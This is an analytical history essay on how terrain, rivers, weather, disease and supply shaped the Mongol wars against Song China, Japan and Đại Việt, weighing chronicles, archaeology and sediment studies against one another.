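Qubilai was leading another army towards the middle Yangzi when he heard that Möngke was dead. He kept going, and that autumn he crossed the river and besieged Ezhou, in what is now Wuhan. So the Mongols had made this difficult crossing fifteen years before their final invasion, without the large fleet they built later. But they could not yet take a well-defended city on the far side quickly, or keep an army there safely while the Song fleet could threaten its route home.

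Qubilai left after a few months, when he learned that his brother Ariq Böke was gathering support for a claim to the throne. Haw attributes this withdrawal, like Batu's from Hungary, to the death of a khan, but the timing suggests that Ariq Böke's moves mattered more to Qubilai than the news of the death. Jia Sidao, the Song chief minister, reported a great victory after his troops killed fewer than 200 of the departing Mongols, and the Song reoccupied the land they had lost.

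### The siege of Xiangyang

When the Mongols returned in strength, they attacked by a different route. Xiangyang and its twin city, Fancheng, faced each other across the Han, which flows south-east into the Yangzi. According to notes on Marco Polo's book at the Digital Silk Road Project, the two cities controlled the junction of two roads south, one from Shaanxi down the Han and the other from the Beijing region. A fleet that got past the cities could sail into the middle of the Song defences.

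Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected to the Mongols in 1261, urged Qubilai to take Xiangyang first and to build a navy. Qubilai gave him joint command with Aju, the son of Uriyangkhadai. They began the siege in the autumn of 1268.

Aju soon decided that he would lose too many men in an assault. His cavalry could surround the walls on land, but Song boats still came up the river. The cities supposedly had enough grain for ten years, though they were short of salt and clothing, and a floating bridge let troops move between them. Aju told Qubilai that his horsemen were unsuited to the work and asked for Chinese infantry. Reinforcements led by Shi Shu, a northern Chinese commander, completed the encirclement. The garrison tried and failed to break out, and the besiegers beheaded many of their prisoners.

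The Mongols then began to close the river. They built two forts downstream, at Baihekou and Lumenshan, and Shi Shu's men started building boats and training crews. Hanson puts this first fleet at 500 river junks. The official history of the Yuan dynasty reports a programme of 5,000 warships and 70,000 men in 1270. The two figures may refer to different stages, but Hanson's is easier to believe for a fleet built beside a siege camp.

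Hanson's account of the main Song attempts to break the blockade is summarised here.

| Date | Song attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1269 | Xia Gui attacks Lumenshan with 3,000 boats | Loses the battle and 50 boats |
| March 1270 | 10,000 men attack from inside Xiangyang | Retreat with heavy losses |
| October 1270 | Fan Wenhu tries to get through by river | Loses 2,000 men and 30 boats |
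| August 1271 | Another relief force approaches | Loses 2,000 men |
| September 1272 | 3,000 men run the blockade | Reach the city, but one of their two commanders dies |
| Later in 1272 | The survivors try to get out again | The Mongols capture many and kill the other commander |

In the last of these fights the Mongols burned straw along the banks to see the boats at night. They had also improved the blockade during the siege. Shi Tianze, an adviser whom Qubilai sent to find out why the siege was taking so long, had a rampart built between the two forts and brought in 20,000 more troops. The besiegers also tried to dam the river or reduce its flow to make the floating bridge useless.

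A HistoryNet article on the Mongol navy also gives the relief fleet of 1269 as 3,000 ships, though it mistakenly places the two cities on the Yangzi. If the number is roughly right, the Song still had far more boats than the Mongols then, and losing fifty can't have crippled them. The three relief forces of 1270–72 together lost at most about 7,000 men, one per cent of an army of 700,000. The blockade was strong, but the Song never seem to have used their full strength against it.

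### Engineers from the Middle East

More than two years into the siege, Qubilai asked the Ilkhan Abaqa, Hülegü's son and successor, for siege engineers. Abaqa sent Isma'il of Hilla and Ala al-Din of Mosul, both from Iraq. They demonstrated their engine in Beijing and then built more at the siege.

The Mongols already had trebuchets, in which a team of men hauled on ropes to swing a long throwing arm. The weight of the stone depended on how many men could pull at once, and the range varied with how well they pulled together. The new engines had a heavy counterweight on the short end of the arm. When released, it fell and swung the arm with the same force each time, so the crew could hit one section of wall repeatedly. Hanson puts the stones at about 75 kilograms, and Pow writes that they were ten times heavier than those the Mongols had thrown before.

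The Chinese called the engine the "Muslim trebuchet". Rashid al-Din called it Frankish, meaning western European, and Pow accepts that origin. Marco Polo claimed that he, his father and his uncle had provided the engines, but the Polos did not reach China until about two years after the siege.

The Mongols used the new engines against Fancheng first, in the winter of 1272–73. They also cut the city off from Xiangyang by destroying the floating bridge between them. Fancheng fell within days of the bombardment, and the besiegers moved their engines across the river. Lü Wenhuan, the commander of Xiangyang, held out a little longer but surrendered in March 1273, after Qubilai offered to let him keep his command if he changed sides.

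Rashid al-Din thought the trebuchets had ended the war quickly. They clearly ended the siege quickly, since Xiangyang had held out for four years before they arrived and then surrendered within a few months. If the city's grain really could have lasted ten years, the blockade alone might have taken until 1278. But the trebuchets would have been much less effective if Song boats had still been able to bring in fresh troops and repair materials.

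### Down the river to Hangzhou

Qubilai apparently launched no other operations against the Song during the siege. In 1274 he gave the general Bayan a large army, most of it Chinese, and a fleet to carry it down the Han. When a strongly fortified town blocked the river, Bayan's men dragged the boats overland and relaunched them downstream. Bayan crossed the Yangzi in January 1275, and Ezhou surrendered almost at once.

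Lü Wenhuan went with Bayan. The Lü family had supplied many of the Song's frontier commanders for more than two decades, and his relatives and former subordinates surrendered one town after another. Qubilai had told Bayan to spare cities that submitted. In March 1275 Jia Sidao brought a large army and fleet up the Yangzi, but they fell apart after a short fight. Bayan entered Jiankang, now Nanjing, soon afterwards.

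At this point Qubilai ordered a halt. According to Bayan's biography in the official history of the Yuan dynasty, the order was to wait until autumn because the heat was at its worst and bad for campaigning. Bayan objected that he had the Song by the throat and that they would escape if he let go. The order is the clearest evidence that heat delayed the conquest, because it gives heat as the reason. But Qubilai also faced a threat in Central Asia from Qaidu, a grandson of Ögedei, and called Bayan north that summer to discuss it. The final advance on Hangzhou did not begin until November.

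Changzhou, a city between Jiankang and the capital, resisted, and Bayan's troops massacred its people. Pow counts only one other such massacre in the campaign. The capital, Hangzhou, surrendered without a fight early in 1276. According to *Notes on Marco Polo*, by the French scholar Paul Pelliot, the captured boy emperor left the city on 25 February and reached Shangdu, Qubilai's summer capital, on 5 June.

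Bayan took about sixteen months to get from Xiangyang to Hangzhou, which is about 800 kilometres away in a straight line. He averaged less than two kilometres a day, slower than nomads moving with all their herds, but this was still extraordinarily fast for an army that had to take over a string of large cities on the way.

Song loyalists escaped by sea with the emperor's two young brothers and kept up the war along the south coast. The elder boy died in 1278. On 19 March 1279 a fleet under Zhang Hongfan, a northern Chinese general, trapped the remaining loyalists at Yamen, near the mouth of the Pearl River. The Song had chained their ships together, and Zhang cut them off from fresh water before he attacked. An official jumped into the sea with the younger boy, the last Song emperor, in his arms. Diaoyucheng surrendered that year, two decades after Möngke's siege.

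### What the Mongols had acquired by the 1270s

The army that took Hangzhou had little in common with the one that invaded Hungary. In his review of Pow's book, Jack Wilson writes that the Mongols adapted their forces to conquer a rugged, wet and densely populated country that was poorly suited to their usual way of fighting. They adapted mostly by recruiting people who already knew how to fight there.

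The Mongols acquired northern Chinese infantry first. Whole districts of the Jin state went over to them between the 1210s and the 1230s, often under local lords who brought their own troops and received high commands in return. These soldiers could dig siege works in summer, garrison captured towns and live on grain. The Mongols used Chinese troops and siege engines at Kaifeng, the Jin capital, in 1232, so they had both before the Song war began.

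The Mongols took much longer to develop an effective navy. In the 1250s they built some ships to attack the islands off Korea, but the Korean navy usually beat them. North China had shipwrights, but the Mongols had few commanders who understood river warfare until Song officers such as Liu Zheng changed sides. Defectors also brought knowledge of the Song defences and, in Lü Wenhuan's case, family ties to the men who ran them.

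North China's taxes helped pay for this. William of Rubruck heard that the northern Chinese paid 15,000 marks of silver a day, besides silk and food. The figure can't be right, since it comes to more than 1,200 tonnes a year, several times the peak output of the Spanish mines at Potosí. But the income was certainly large, and it let Qubilai feed an army in one place for years without grazing land or plunder.

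### How much of the delay was due to terrain?

The war falls into seven periods, and in two of them the main cause of delay lay outside the Song state.

| Period | Approximate years | Main Mongol effort | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1235–41 | 7 | Raids on Sichuan and the Han valley | Too few garrisons to hold captured towns |
| 1241–51 | 10 | Smaller attacks, including one on Sichuan in 1246 | Gaps between khans, and the hill forts |
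| 1251–59 | 8 | Dali, then Möngke's invasion | Preparation, and the siege of Diaoyucheng |
| 1259–68 | 9 | No major offensive | The struggle between Qubilai and Ariq Böke, and its aftermath |
| 1268–73 | 4½ | Siege of Xiangyang | Strong walls and supply by river |
| 1273–76 | 3 | Bayan's advance | Preparation, the summer of 1275 and threats in Central Asia |
| 1276–79 | 3 | Pursuit of the loyalists | The Song fleet |

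On this rough count, the Mongols spent nearly nineteen of the forty-four years without a settled ruler or recovering from a struggle over who it should be. Politics was not the only cause, because terrain and politics prolonged each other's delays. The second gap began when Möngke died on a campaign that a hill fort had stalled. The Mongols took thirty-three years to begin a workable attack. Once Qubilai committed to a fleet and the Han route, they reached Hangzhou in about seven and a half years.

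Two other wars help separate the effects of terrain from those of wealth. North China, ruled by the Jin, was rich, populous and full of walled cities, but mostly drier and more open than the south. The Mongols took from 1211 to 1234 to conquer it. Korea was small and much poorer, with rugged hills and a court on an offshore island, and it held out from 1231 to 1259. The comparisons are inexact because the Mongols often had larger campaigns elsewhere, and the Jin also faced rebellion, drought and a Song attack. Still, it seems that a rich state with walled cities could hold off the Mongols for about two decades without much help from terrain, and that a much weaker state could do so on difficult land. The Song had wealth, walls and difficult land, and lasted longer than either the Jin or Korea.

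The Song government both strengthened and weakened the defence. Only an effective government could have built dozens of forts in Sichuan and kept a besieged city supplied by river for years. But the court distrusted its generals. It moved them between posts so that they could not become close to their troops, and left senior positions empty. Some sources accuse Jia Sidao of hiding the siege of Xiangyang from the emperor. Hanson concludes that many commanders defected because of Jia's decisions.

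Pow considers mass defection the most important reason for the Mongol victory. He thinks the Song still had a huge capacity to resist after 1273 but that the new trebuchets had convinced them resistance was hopeless. He is persuasive about their capacity to resist, but the trebuchets are a less likely cause of the despair, because Song engineers were building their own versions within the year. After Xiangyang fell, the Mongols had a clear way into the Yangzi and a commander whose relatives held many of the towns along it. Those were reason enough for a local governor to surrender, especially when Qubilai was offering to let him keep his post.

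Song-controlled waterways, together with the walled cities and hill forts that boats could supply, therefore hindered the Mongols in Song China more than any other physical limit. The evidence for this is strong. Aju reported during the siege of Xiangyang that cavalry could not do the job, and the city fell only after the Mongols had closed the river. Disease probably killed Möngke, and heat helped delay Bayan in 1275, but neither would have stopped the conquest for long. The Mongols completely overcame the rivers and walls, and in 1281 Qubilai sent former Song ships and sailors against Japan.

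## The sea crossing to Japan

Qubilai made his first demands on Japan in the 1260s, when Korea had submitted to the Mongols and the Song still held southern China. He sent three embassies between 1267 and 1271, according to Yoshifumi Ikeda, the archaeologist whose team found the first Mongol wrecks off Japan (*The Mongol Invasions and Underwater Archaeology*, lecture, 2022). The shogunate, the military government at Kamakura, answered none. Qubilai sent an army across the strait from Korea in 1274 and a much larger force in 1281. Both failed, and Japanese tradition credits two storms, the *kamikaze* or "divine winds".

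### What a fleet could not carry

A steppe army that went by sea had to leave most of its horses behind. According to Ikeda, the fleet of 1274 had three kinds of vessel: large ships for men and horses, light attack boats, and boats for water and probably other supplies. The traditional count is 300 of each. If 25,000 soldiers had brought five ponies each, as they might have on land, each large ship would have carried more than 400 ponies. Even one pony per man would have meant 83 on each ship, in addition to the men.

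The ponies also had to eat and drink on the way. At the rates Smith used for Syria, fifty ponies need about 950 litres of water and 210 kilograms of dry fodder a day, so two weeks at sea would take more than 13 tonnes of water. The commanders could have brought mounts for only a small part of the army, so most of the men fought on foot. This was normal for the Korean and Chinese troops, but it deprived the Mongols of most of what made them dangerous.

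Foraging was also difficult, because an army on a beach could draw only on its ships and the ground it had taken. It could not ride away from a defeat, and the feigned retreat was of little use with the sea behind it. The commanders also could not choose their season as they did on the steppe. The strait has strong north-westerly winds in winter and typhoons in late summer, so a delayed campaign could run into dangerous weather.

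### Two weeks in November 1274

The invaders landed on Tsushima, an island between Korea and Japan, on 5 November. Kyoto Journal describes a fight there that left the defenders dead in less than a day. The fleet went on to the island of Iki and reached Hakata Bay, on the north coast of Kyushu, around 19 November.

The landing in 1274 went well for the Mongols at first. According to *Saved by the Wind*, an article on Nippon.com, their short bows outranged those of the Japanese, and their gongs and exploding shells terrified the horses. The defenders fell back, and the invaders returned to their ships for the night. Ikeda says the Mongols burned the town of Hakata and left. He reports that historians now tend to see the expedition as something close to a threat. If that is right, the Mongols were hardly trying to conquer Japan that year, though they did fail to make it submit.

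According to the official history of the Yuan dynasty, the army withdrew because it was in disorder and had run out of arrows. In the Korean official history, the Korean commander wanted to fight on, but the Mongol general overruled him because the troops were tired and the enemy was growing in number. Both explanations fit an army that depended on what its ships had brought, whereas on the steppe it could have withdrawn for a month to rest and make arrows.

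The same two histories disagree about the weather. The Korean one reports that a night storm drove ships onto the rocks and that more than 13,500 men never returned. The Yuan account of the 1274 expedition mentions no storm, although a storm would have been a better excuse for the withdrawal than a shortage of arrows. A courtier in Kyoto wrote in his diary that a contrary wind had blown the enemy home, but he was reporting news from several hundred kilometres away. The *Hachiman gudōkun*, an account of the invasions written to glorify a shrine's god, says only that the ships were gone by morning, although a divine wind would have suited its purpose.

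A typhoon would also have been out of season, since few reach Japan in late November, though an ordinary winter gale could still have wrecked ships on the way home. The evidence makes some bad weather likely, but it is weak evidence for a typhoon and weaker still for one that forced the army to leave. According to the Korean account, the general had already decided to withdraw.

### How large were the fleets?

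The traditional figures, as Ikeda gives them, are in this table. The last row divides men by ships.

| | 1274 | 1281, eastern fleet | 1281, southern fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailed from | Korea | Korea | Lower Yangzi region |
| Ships | 900 | 900 | 3,500 |
| Men | 39,700 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Men per ship | 44 | 44 | 29 |

Many historians doubt these numbers. For 1274, Kyoto Journal cites the military historian Stephen Turnbull's estimate of 16,600 men in the same 900 ships. It says most books put the number of defenders between 3,000 and 6,000. The official Yuan history claims that 102,000 Japanese opposed the landing, at least seventeen times the number in most books.

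The most thorough challenge is the historian Thomas Conlan's. *In Little Need of Divine Intervention* (Conlan 2001) argues that the Japanese could fight the Mongols to a standstill without any help from the wind. Conlan translated nearly seventy administrative documents from the time, along with the picture scrolls of Takezaki Suenaga, a Kyushu warrior who fought in both invasions. These records are closer to the fighting than the dynastic histories and the shrine's account, whose writers had reasons to exaggerate the enemy's strength. They also suggest that the fighting was on a small scale, since Takezaki rode into battle in 1274 with only a handful of companions. If the defenders numbered a few thousand and still held their ground, the invaders are unlikely to have outnumbered them twenty or thirty to one.

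That last step is a good argument against a very large landing force in 1274 and a fair one against the eastern army of 1281, both of which fought at Hakata. It shows little about the southern army, which never attacked the town. The ratio of men to ships doesn't help either, because a seagoing ship could easily hold 29 men. The figure of 3,500 ships is doubtful, and there is no independent check on it. If Mongol units usually fielded seven men in ten, as Smith estimates, 140,000 would fall to about 98,000, and the real number may have been far lower.

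Conlan's *Myth, Memory, and the Scrolls of the Mongol Invasions of Japan* dates the scrolls to between the invasions and Takezaki's death in the 1320s. Takezaki paid for them and appears in them as a hero, so they are biased too, but he had no motive to understate the size of the enemy force.

### The wall and the missed meeting

After the first invasion Qubilai sent more envoys, and the shogunate beheaded them. From 1276 it prepared for another invasion by making the Kyushu provinces build sections of a stone wall behind the beaches of Hakata Bay. The wall ran for about 20 kilometres and was only two or three metres high, much weaker than the ramparts of Xiangyang. But attackers had to reach it from boats, across open sand, and had little room to set up siege engines. Warriors from Kyushu and western Japan were in place behind it long before the enemy arrived.

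Qubilai planned to invade Japan in 1281 with two fleets. The eastern one would sail from Korea, and the southern one, raised from the newly conquered Song, would cross from the Yangzi region. They were to meet at Iki at the beginning of July. The eastern fleet left in late May, took Tsushima and Iki, and went on without waiting for the southern fleet, reaching Hakata Bay on about 23 June.

In Ikeda's account, the wall and the men behind it kept the invaders out of the town. They landed instead on Shika, an island joined to the mainland by a sandbar at the mouth of the bay, and tried to reach Hakata from there. The Japanese stopped them again, and the fleet withdrew to Iki. The Korean history adds that sickness killed more than 3,000 men, which is plausible for an army packed into ships in early summer.

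The southern fleet was late. Its commander fell ill and Qubilai had to replace him. The ships then left in groups, and the whole force did not assemble at Hirado, off the north-western corner of Kyushu, until the second week of August. One of its generals, Fan Wenhu, had failed to break the blockade of Xiangyang when he was a Song commander. The combined force was to enter Imari Bay, between Hirado and Hakata, and then go on to Hakata.

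Throughout the summer Japanese warriors attacked the ships from small boats, often at night. They climbed aboard and fought hand to hand, where the Mongols' bows were less useful. The invaders chained ships together to make boarding harder, but this also made it harder for the ships to scatter in a storm. A famous picture in Takezaki's scrolls shows him cutting an enemy's throat on deck during a boarding attack a few days after the typhoon, when the Japanese were finishing off the survivors. It illustrates how the warriors boarded ships, but not how much damage they did in June and July.

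The typhoon struck on the night of 15 August. By then the invaders had been off Kyushu for more than seven weeks without a secure foothold on the main island. Ikeda estimates that the southern fleet lost 70 to 80 per cent of its men and the eastern force 20 to 30 per cent. If the traditional troop totals are right, between 78,000 and 92,000 men were lost. Fan Wenhu escaped, leaving thousands of soldiers without ships or horses on Takashima, the island at the mouth of Imari Bay. The Japanese killed or captured them over the following days.

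### A winning army or a stalled one?

The eastern army had attacked Hakata, failed twice and gone back to Iki. The old story that only the wind saved a nearly beaten country is therefore wrong for the part of the campaign that the Japanese actually fought. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Mongol Invasions of Northeast Asia*, religious orders got more of the credit and rewards than the warriors did. This helps explain the story's popularity, since temples and shrines had prayed for deliverance and could claim the storm as their own work. The defeated generals also had good reason to blame the weather.

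But Conlan's case is incomplete, because nobody knows whether the southern army would have attacked the wall, or with what result. That army had just arrived and, by the traditional count, made up five of every seven men in the invasion. The wall covered Hakata Bay, and a force that size might have landed further west and marched around it. It would have had to go on foot, over hilly country and away from its supplies, with few horsemen to scout or screen it. The attempt might have failed, but the typhoon prevented it, and to that extent the storm did decide the campaign.

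The storm was so destructive largely because the army was still at sea when it struck. The two fleets had failed to meet on time, and the seven weeks they lost brought them into the worst of the season. The defence at Hakata also helped keep the men aboard. If the fleets had met as planned and taken Hakata in July, an August typhoon would have wrecked ships at anchor while most of the soldiers were ashore. On the steppe, the same delay would have left an army with thinner horses.

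### Flood layers in coastal lakes

Geologists have looked for traces of the storms in lakes just behind beaches. In normal years fine mud settles on the bottom, but a large storm throws seawater over the beach and leaves a layer of denser, sandier material rich in strontium, an element common in marine sediment.

Woodruff, Kanamaru and colleagues (2015), in *Depositional evidence for the Kamikaze typhoons*, took cores from Lake Daija, a lagoon on the island of Amakusa, more than 100 kilometres south of the wreck site. A barrier beach two to three metres high separates it from the sea. They first checked the method on known storms and found layers matching the typhoons of 1954 and 1965. The two most prominent layers in the 2,000-year record, between 185 and 189 centimetres down, date to the late thirteenth century. Since only typhoons of category 3 or stronger have left layers there in modern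 times, the team infers that the storms behind these two layers were at least that strong.

The sediment layers are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for a storm in 1274 than they look. Radiocarbon dating of leaves and seeds cannot distinguish 1274 from 1281, or from a storm a decade earlier or later, and the sediment does not show the month. Woodruff and colleagues match the layers to the two invasions because the chronicles mention two storms, so the match cannot confirm the chronicles. They also find that strong typhoons were more common around that time than they are today, which makes two storms seven years apart less surprising but also means that more storms could have left the second layer.

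Tsunamis leave similar layers. Ladlow, Woodruff and colleagues (2019), in *A fluvially derived flood deposit dating to the Kamikaze typhoons near Nagasaki*, tried to rule them out with cores from Lake Kawahara, 40 kilometres north of Daija. The layer that stands out there is six centimetres thick near the river mouth, thins to less than one centimetre towards the sea, and contains little strontium. The mud must have come down the river, as it would in a typhoon with heavy rain but in few tsunamis.

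But Kawahara has only one such layer, which probably dates from between 1155 and 1487. Ladlow and colleagues assign it to the 1281 storm, which historians generally consider the stronger, but allow that it might record both storms. The lakes therefore add useful support for a great typhoon in 1281, which several written accounts describe and which fell in the right season. They add little to what the chronicles tell us about whether one struck in 1274.

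### The ships off Takashima

For centuries, fishermen off the southern shore of Takashima brought up jars in their nets. Archaeologists began work there in 1980, and in the 1990s they found a wooden anchor more than six metres long, with three smaller ones set in the same direction. Many ships had evidently anchored there. For a long time they found no hulls, because shipworm, a wood-eating mollusc, destroys timber within about five years unless it is buried in mud.

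Ikeda's team therefore mapped the layers beneath the seabed with sonar. They found more than a hundred buried objects in Imari Bay, sorted the echoes into eight types and dug where a ship seemed most likely. *Discovery of a Mongol Invasion Wreck at the Takashima Seabed Site* describes the first hull, which lay about a metre beneath the seabed in 20 to 25 metres of water. Its keel was half a metre wide, and the team could trace it for 12 metres, with planks still in order on both sides. Ikeda estimated that the ship had been more than 20 metres long. The team confirmed this wreck in 2011 and a second in 2015.

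Excavations in 2023 and 2024 uncovered the third ship. The Matsuura City Board of Education (2025), in *On the 2025 Excavation of the Takashima Seabed Site*, assigns it to the southern fleet because its pottery is of the right date and crosswise partitions divide the hull, as in other Chinese ships. Korean ships of the period had flat bottoms, and divers have yet to find one in the bay. In October 2026 researchers announced that about 15 metres of the third ship survive, which suggests an original length of roughly 30 metres, according to Fukuoka Now's *Mongol-invasion wreck reveals gaming pieces and ship's scale* (2026). They plan to dig again in 2027. The ship had living quarters, and Urbanus (2026), in *Playing Cards Found in Mongol Invasion Shipwreck Off Japan*, reports five dice and 29 small gaming cards among the finds and suggests that it was the fleet's mother ship. Its size and living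 quarters are weak evidence for that, because there are only two other hulls to compare it with. The dice are consistent with an army that spent much of the summer waiting.

The wrecks confirm that a Chinese fleet was lost here in about 1281, and their position fits a typhoon whose southerly winds drove ships onto the island's southern shore. They can't confirm the fleet's size, because archaeologists have found only three of the nearly 3,000 ships that by tradition sank in the bay. It is also uncertain why the second wreck sank. It held so much stone, much of it towards the bow, that Ikeda wonders whether somebody sank it on purpose.

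The hulls also give some reason to doubt an old explanation of the disaster, that the ships were badly made. The first two wrecks were seagoing ships with true keels and V-shaped bottoms, and shipwrights had sealed the first one's keel with lime plaster. Some writers had supposed that much of the fleet consisted of river boats. The History Blog (2011) repeats the common claim that Qubilai had his navies built from scratch in less than a year. Earlier finds of loose timbers with crowded nail holes seemed to support this, since they could be reused wood. But because the wrecked ships differ in size, Ikeda thinks officials requisitioned many vessels already in use around the ports of departure, which would make hasty building a less important factor.

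Three hulls are too few to show that a fleet of thousands was well built, and heavier ships may have been more likely to survive in the mud. The hulls also don't test the claim of poor construction for 1274, when Korean shipwrights built the fleet in a few months. Ikeda has a simple explanation for why the Korean-built fleet survived better in 1281, which is that much of the eastern force may have been at Iki when the typhoon came and gone straight home. Its better survival therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Chinese ships were worse.

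### The third invasion

After the defeat, Qubilai ordered new ships, and the shogunate kept its coastal guard in place for years in case he used them. But the levies of timber, grain and sailors caused unrest in southern China, and he had other wars. According to the official Yuan history, he put Japan aside in 1286 because it had never attacked him, while Đại Việt was troubling his border. He needed ships there too, including the supply fleet of 1287–88. Unseen Japan notes that he died in 1294 before a third invasion could sail, and that the empire had many other uses for its resources. His successors sent envoys to Japan but no army.

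Fear of another typhoon may have played a part in this, but the recorded reason is political. Qubilai's fleets could still cross open water, and one landed an army in Java in 1293. But in Japan the Mongols never managed to land enough men and horses against a waiting enemy and keep them fed until they had won a port. The evidence that the crossing crippled their usual way of war is strong for 1281, when the army spent more than seven weeks trying to get a foothold, and reasonable for 1274, provided Qubilai wanted more than a raid.

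## Heat, disease and supply in Đại Việt

Đại Việt bordered Yunnan and Guangxi, so the Mongols could march in without first fighting their way ashore. They invaded three times in thirty years, and each time they took the capital, Thăng Long (now Hanoi), within about five weeks of crossing the frontier, but later left. Writers on both sides mention heat, sickness and hunger. These might have beaten any northern army, or the ruling Trần dynasty might have made them much worse.

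### An empty capital

The Trần had been fishermen on the coast south of the Red River delta. According to Vu (2017), in *The Mongol Navy*, they travelled in long, light boats with at least thirty oarsmen and sometimes a hundred. When a Mongol army came near, the court and much of its army left by water for the lower delta, the coast or the islands of Hạ Long Bay. Horsemen could not easily follow them through the channels and paddy fields.

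Thăng Long was of little use to the Mongols without the court. In Song China, a governor who surrendered usually handed over his granaries and officials, but in Thăng Long in 1285 the Mongols found that the Vietnamese had removed the grain. The invaders always arrived in winter, after the main rice harvest, when the crop was already stored and its owners could move or hide it.

An army of 60,000 men needs roughly 60 tonnes of rice a day, at a kilogram each, plus feed for its horses. The Mongols could bring the rice from China by road, forage for it locally, or ship it in. Whichever they chose, the Vietnamese could attack the porters, foragers or transport ships instead of the main army. The invaders also had only perhaps four months to catch the emperor or make him give in before the hot, wet season started in about May.

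| | 1257–58 | 1285 | 1287–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main army enters | January | Late January | Late December |
| Takes Thăng Long | Late January | About 19 February | Early February |
| Stays in the city | Nine days | Under four months | About a month |
| Season when it leaves | Cool | Hot and wet | Early spring |
| Main complaint | Heat and illness | Rain, heat and disease | Lack of food |

Only the army of 1285 was still in Thăng Long when summer came, so heat cannot explain all three withdrawals.

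### Nine days in 1258

Uriyangkhadai wanted to cross Đại Việt to attack the Song from the south. He sent three envoys, and Emperor Trần Thái Tông, who paid tribute to the Song, jailed them all. The armies met on the Red River, upstream of the capital, on 17 January 1258. The emperor and many of his men rode elephants, which ran amok after Aju told his archers to shoot at the animals' feet.

Uriyangkhadai had planned to seize the Vietnamese boats first, which might have trapped the emperor. But his leading troops attacked as soon as they crossed the river, and the emperor escaped downstream. In Thăng Long the Mongols found their envoys tied up in jail, one of them dead. They massacred the inhabitants and left nine days later.

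The official history of the Yuan dynasty attributes Uriyangkhadai's January withdrawal to hot weather. That is hard to believe, because January is Hanoi's coolest month, averaging about 17°C, and most of his men came from Yunnan, not the steppe. The Vietnamese annals report that many of the invaders fell ill. This is more credible, because the annalists had little reason to invent a detail that made the Vietnamese victory less impressive.

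Vu suggests that the horses suffered too, because local grass was short and steppe horses did badly on rice straw. Part of the evidence comes from horses that Chinese officials bought in the nineteenth century, and it fits poorly with Smith's account of ponies that could live on bark and roots. Nine days is also a short time for horses to starve.

Uriyangkhadai may never have meant to stay. Modern estimates of his army range from 13,000 to 25,000 men, too few to hold the country, and he needed them against the Song. He offered peace terms as he left, and the Trần soon agreed to send tribute every three years. Vu calls the campaign the first Mongol defeat anywhere, but the Mongols had failed before, as in their attack on Sichuan in 1246. The Vietnamese did drive the last Mongols from the capital, on 29 January according to Vietnamese annals. The retreating soldiers were too weak to loot, and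 local people mockingly called them "the Buddhist enemies". Sickness probably hastened the retreat, but heat probably played little part in it.

### The summer of 1285

In 1282 Qubilai sent the general Sodu by sea to attack Champa, a group of kingdoms in what is now central Vietnam. Sodu took the coast but could not catch the king, and 15,000 men the Yuan had gathered to help him deserted on the march. Qubilai then demanded a land route to Champa through Đại Việt. Đại Việt's Trần rulers refused, and in late January 1285 Qubilai's son Togan crossed the border.

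Togan had prepared much better than Uriyangkhadai. He brought Chinese doctors and set up supply posts about 15 kilometres apart, all the way back to China. When rivers blocked his way, his general Omar built boats. Togan took Thăng Long, Sodu marched up from the south to meet him, and a third force came down from Yunnan.

By April Đại Việt was close to defeat. Several Trần princes had surrendered, and the emperor, Trần Nhân Tông, had sent his youngest sister to Togan in the hope of peace. The emperor and his father, who had abdicated but still shared power, fled to an island in Hạ Long Bay. A Yuan force captured their treasure and many of their people there, but the two rulers escaped by boat and reached territory behind Sodu's army.

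Their commander, Trần Hưng Đạo, had meanwhile targeted Togan's supply line. Trần princes held estates around the capital, each with its own private troops, and Togan had marched past many of these estates. Their troops now attacked the supply posts, raided camps at night and dug holes in roads and fields to trap horses. By May the Yuan army was short of food, and Togan sent Sodu to seize the stores at the Trần's home base near the coast.

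Then the rains came, and the Yuan history describes flooded camps, widespread sickness and many deaths. Togan ordered a retreat in June, and the Vietnamese attacked his scattered forces on the rivers and in the border passes. Some of the Vietnamese troops were Song refugees whose old uniforms badly confused the Yuan army. Sodu died in battle on 24 June. Togan's men are supposed to have carried him over the border inside a bronze container to protect him from poisoned arrows.

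Stronger evidence of disease comes from that August, when Qubilai ordered another invasion. His court objected that in Đại Việt "the nasty air killed more people than knives and swords" and that soldiers sent in the seventh month were bound to die of disease. The advisers may simply have wanted to stop the war, but Qubilai took the warning seriously enough to postpone the campaign.

Hunger was easier to avoid than disease. In northern Champa, Sodu's men had cleared land and reportedly harvested 150,000 piculs of rice, about 9,000 tonnes, in one summer. A Yuan army could evidently feed itself in this climate given an undisturbed growing season, but Trần Hưng Đạo prevented Togan from getting one in the Red River delta.

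### The rice fleet

For the third invasion, Qubilai tried to solve both problems by starting in winter and sending the army's food by sea. Zhang Wenhu had 70 ships carrying 170,000 piculs of rice, or about 10,000 tonnes. At a kilogram per man per day, that would have fed 100,000 men for a hundred days. Omar had about 500 warships to clear the way.

Togan crossed the border at the end of December 1287. One wing of his army won all seventeen battles it fought on the way south. Omar defeated the Vietnamese navy at Vân Đồn, an island trading port in Hạ Long Bay, then hurried inland to join Togan and left the heavy rice ships to follow.

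Trần Khánh Dư, the commander whom Omar had just beaten, attacked the convoy. The Vietnamese sank only 11 of the 70 ships, but Zhang fled to Hainan with the rest, so none of the rice reached the army. Climate played no part in this loss. If Omar had left some of his 500 warships with the convoy, most of the rice might have arrived.

Togan and Omar did not yet know what had happened. They took the capital, Thăng Long, in early February and sent men out to search for food. On 5 March the army abandoned the city and went back to Vạn Kiếp, its fortified base to the north-east. According to the Yuan history, Togan's generals told him that the country had no walled towns to hold and no granaries to feed the army, that the rice ships had not come, and that the weather was growing hot. Togan agreed to go home. He would march to Guangxi, and Omar would take the fleet down the Bạch Đằng River to the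 sea.

The generals' reasons for leaving are the best evidence for why the Mongols could not stay in Đại Việt. They named the lack of food first and the heat second. They were anticipating the summer heat, since they decided to leave before it arrived.

### Tide and stakes on the Bạch Đằng

Trần Hưng Đạo knew the route the fleet had to take. His men drove rows of sharpened tree trunks into the riverbed and along the banks near the river's mouth. According to Flinders University's *Stakes point to Vietnam's glorious victory*, the stakes were meant to hole or trap the ships as the tide fell.

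At high water, ships could pass over the submerged points. Tides on this coast normally rise and fall only once a day. The tidal range is now about 2.6 to 3.6 metres at the strongest tides, but only 0.5 to 1 metre at the weakest. If the range was similar in 1288, Trần Hưng Đạo had to choose the right day as well as the right hour, because on a day of weak tides the water might never have dropped far enough.

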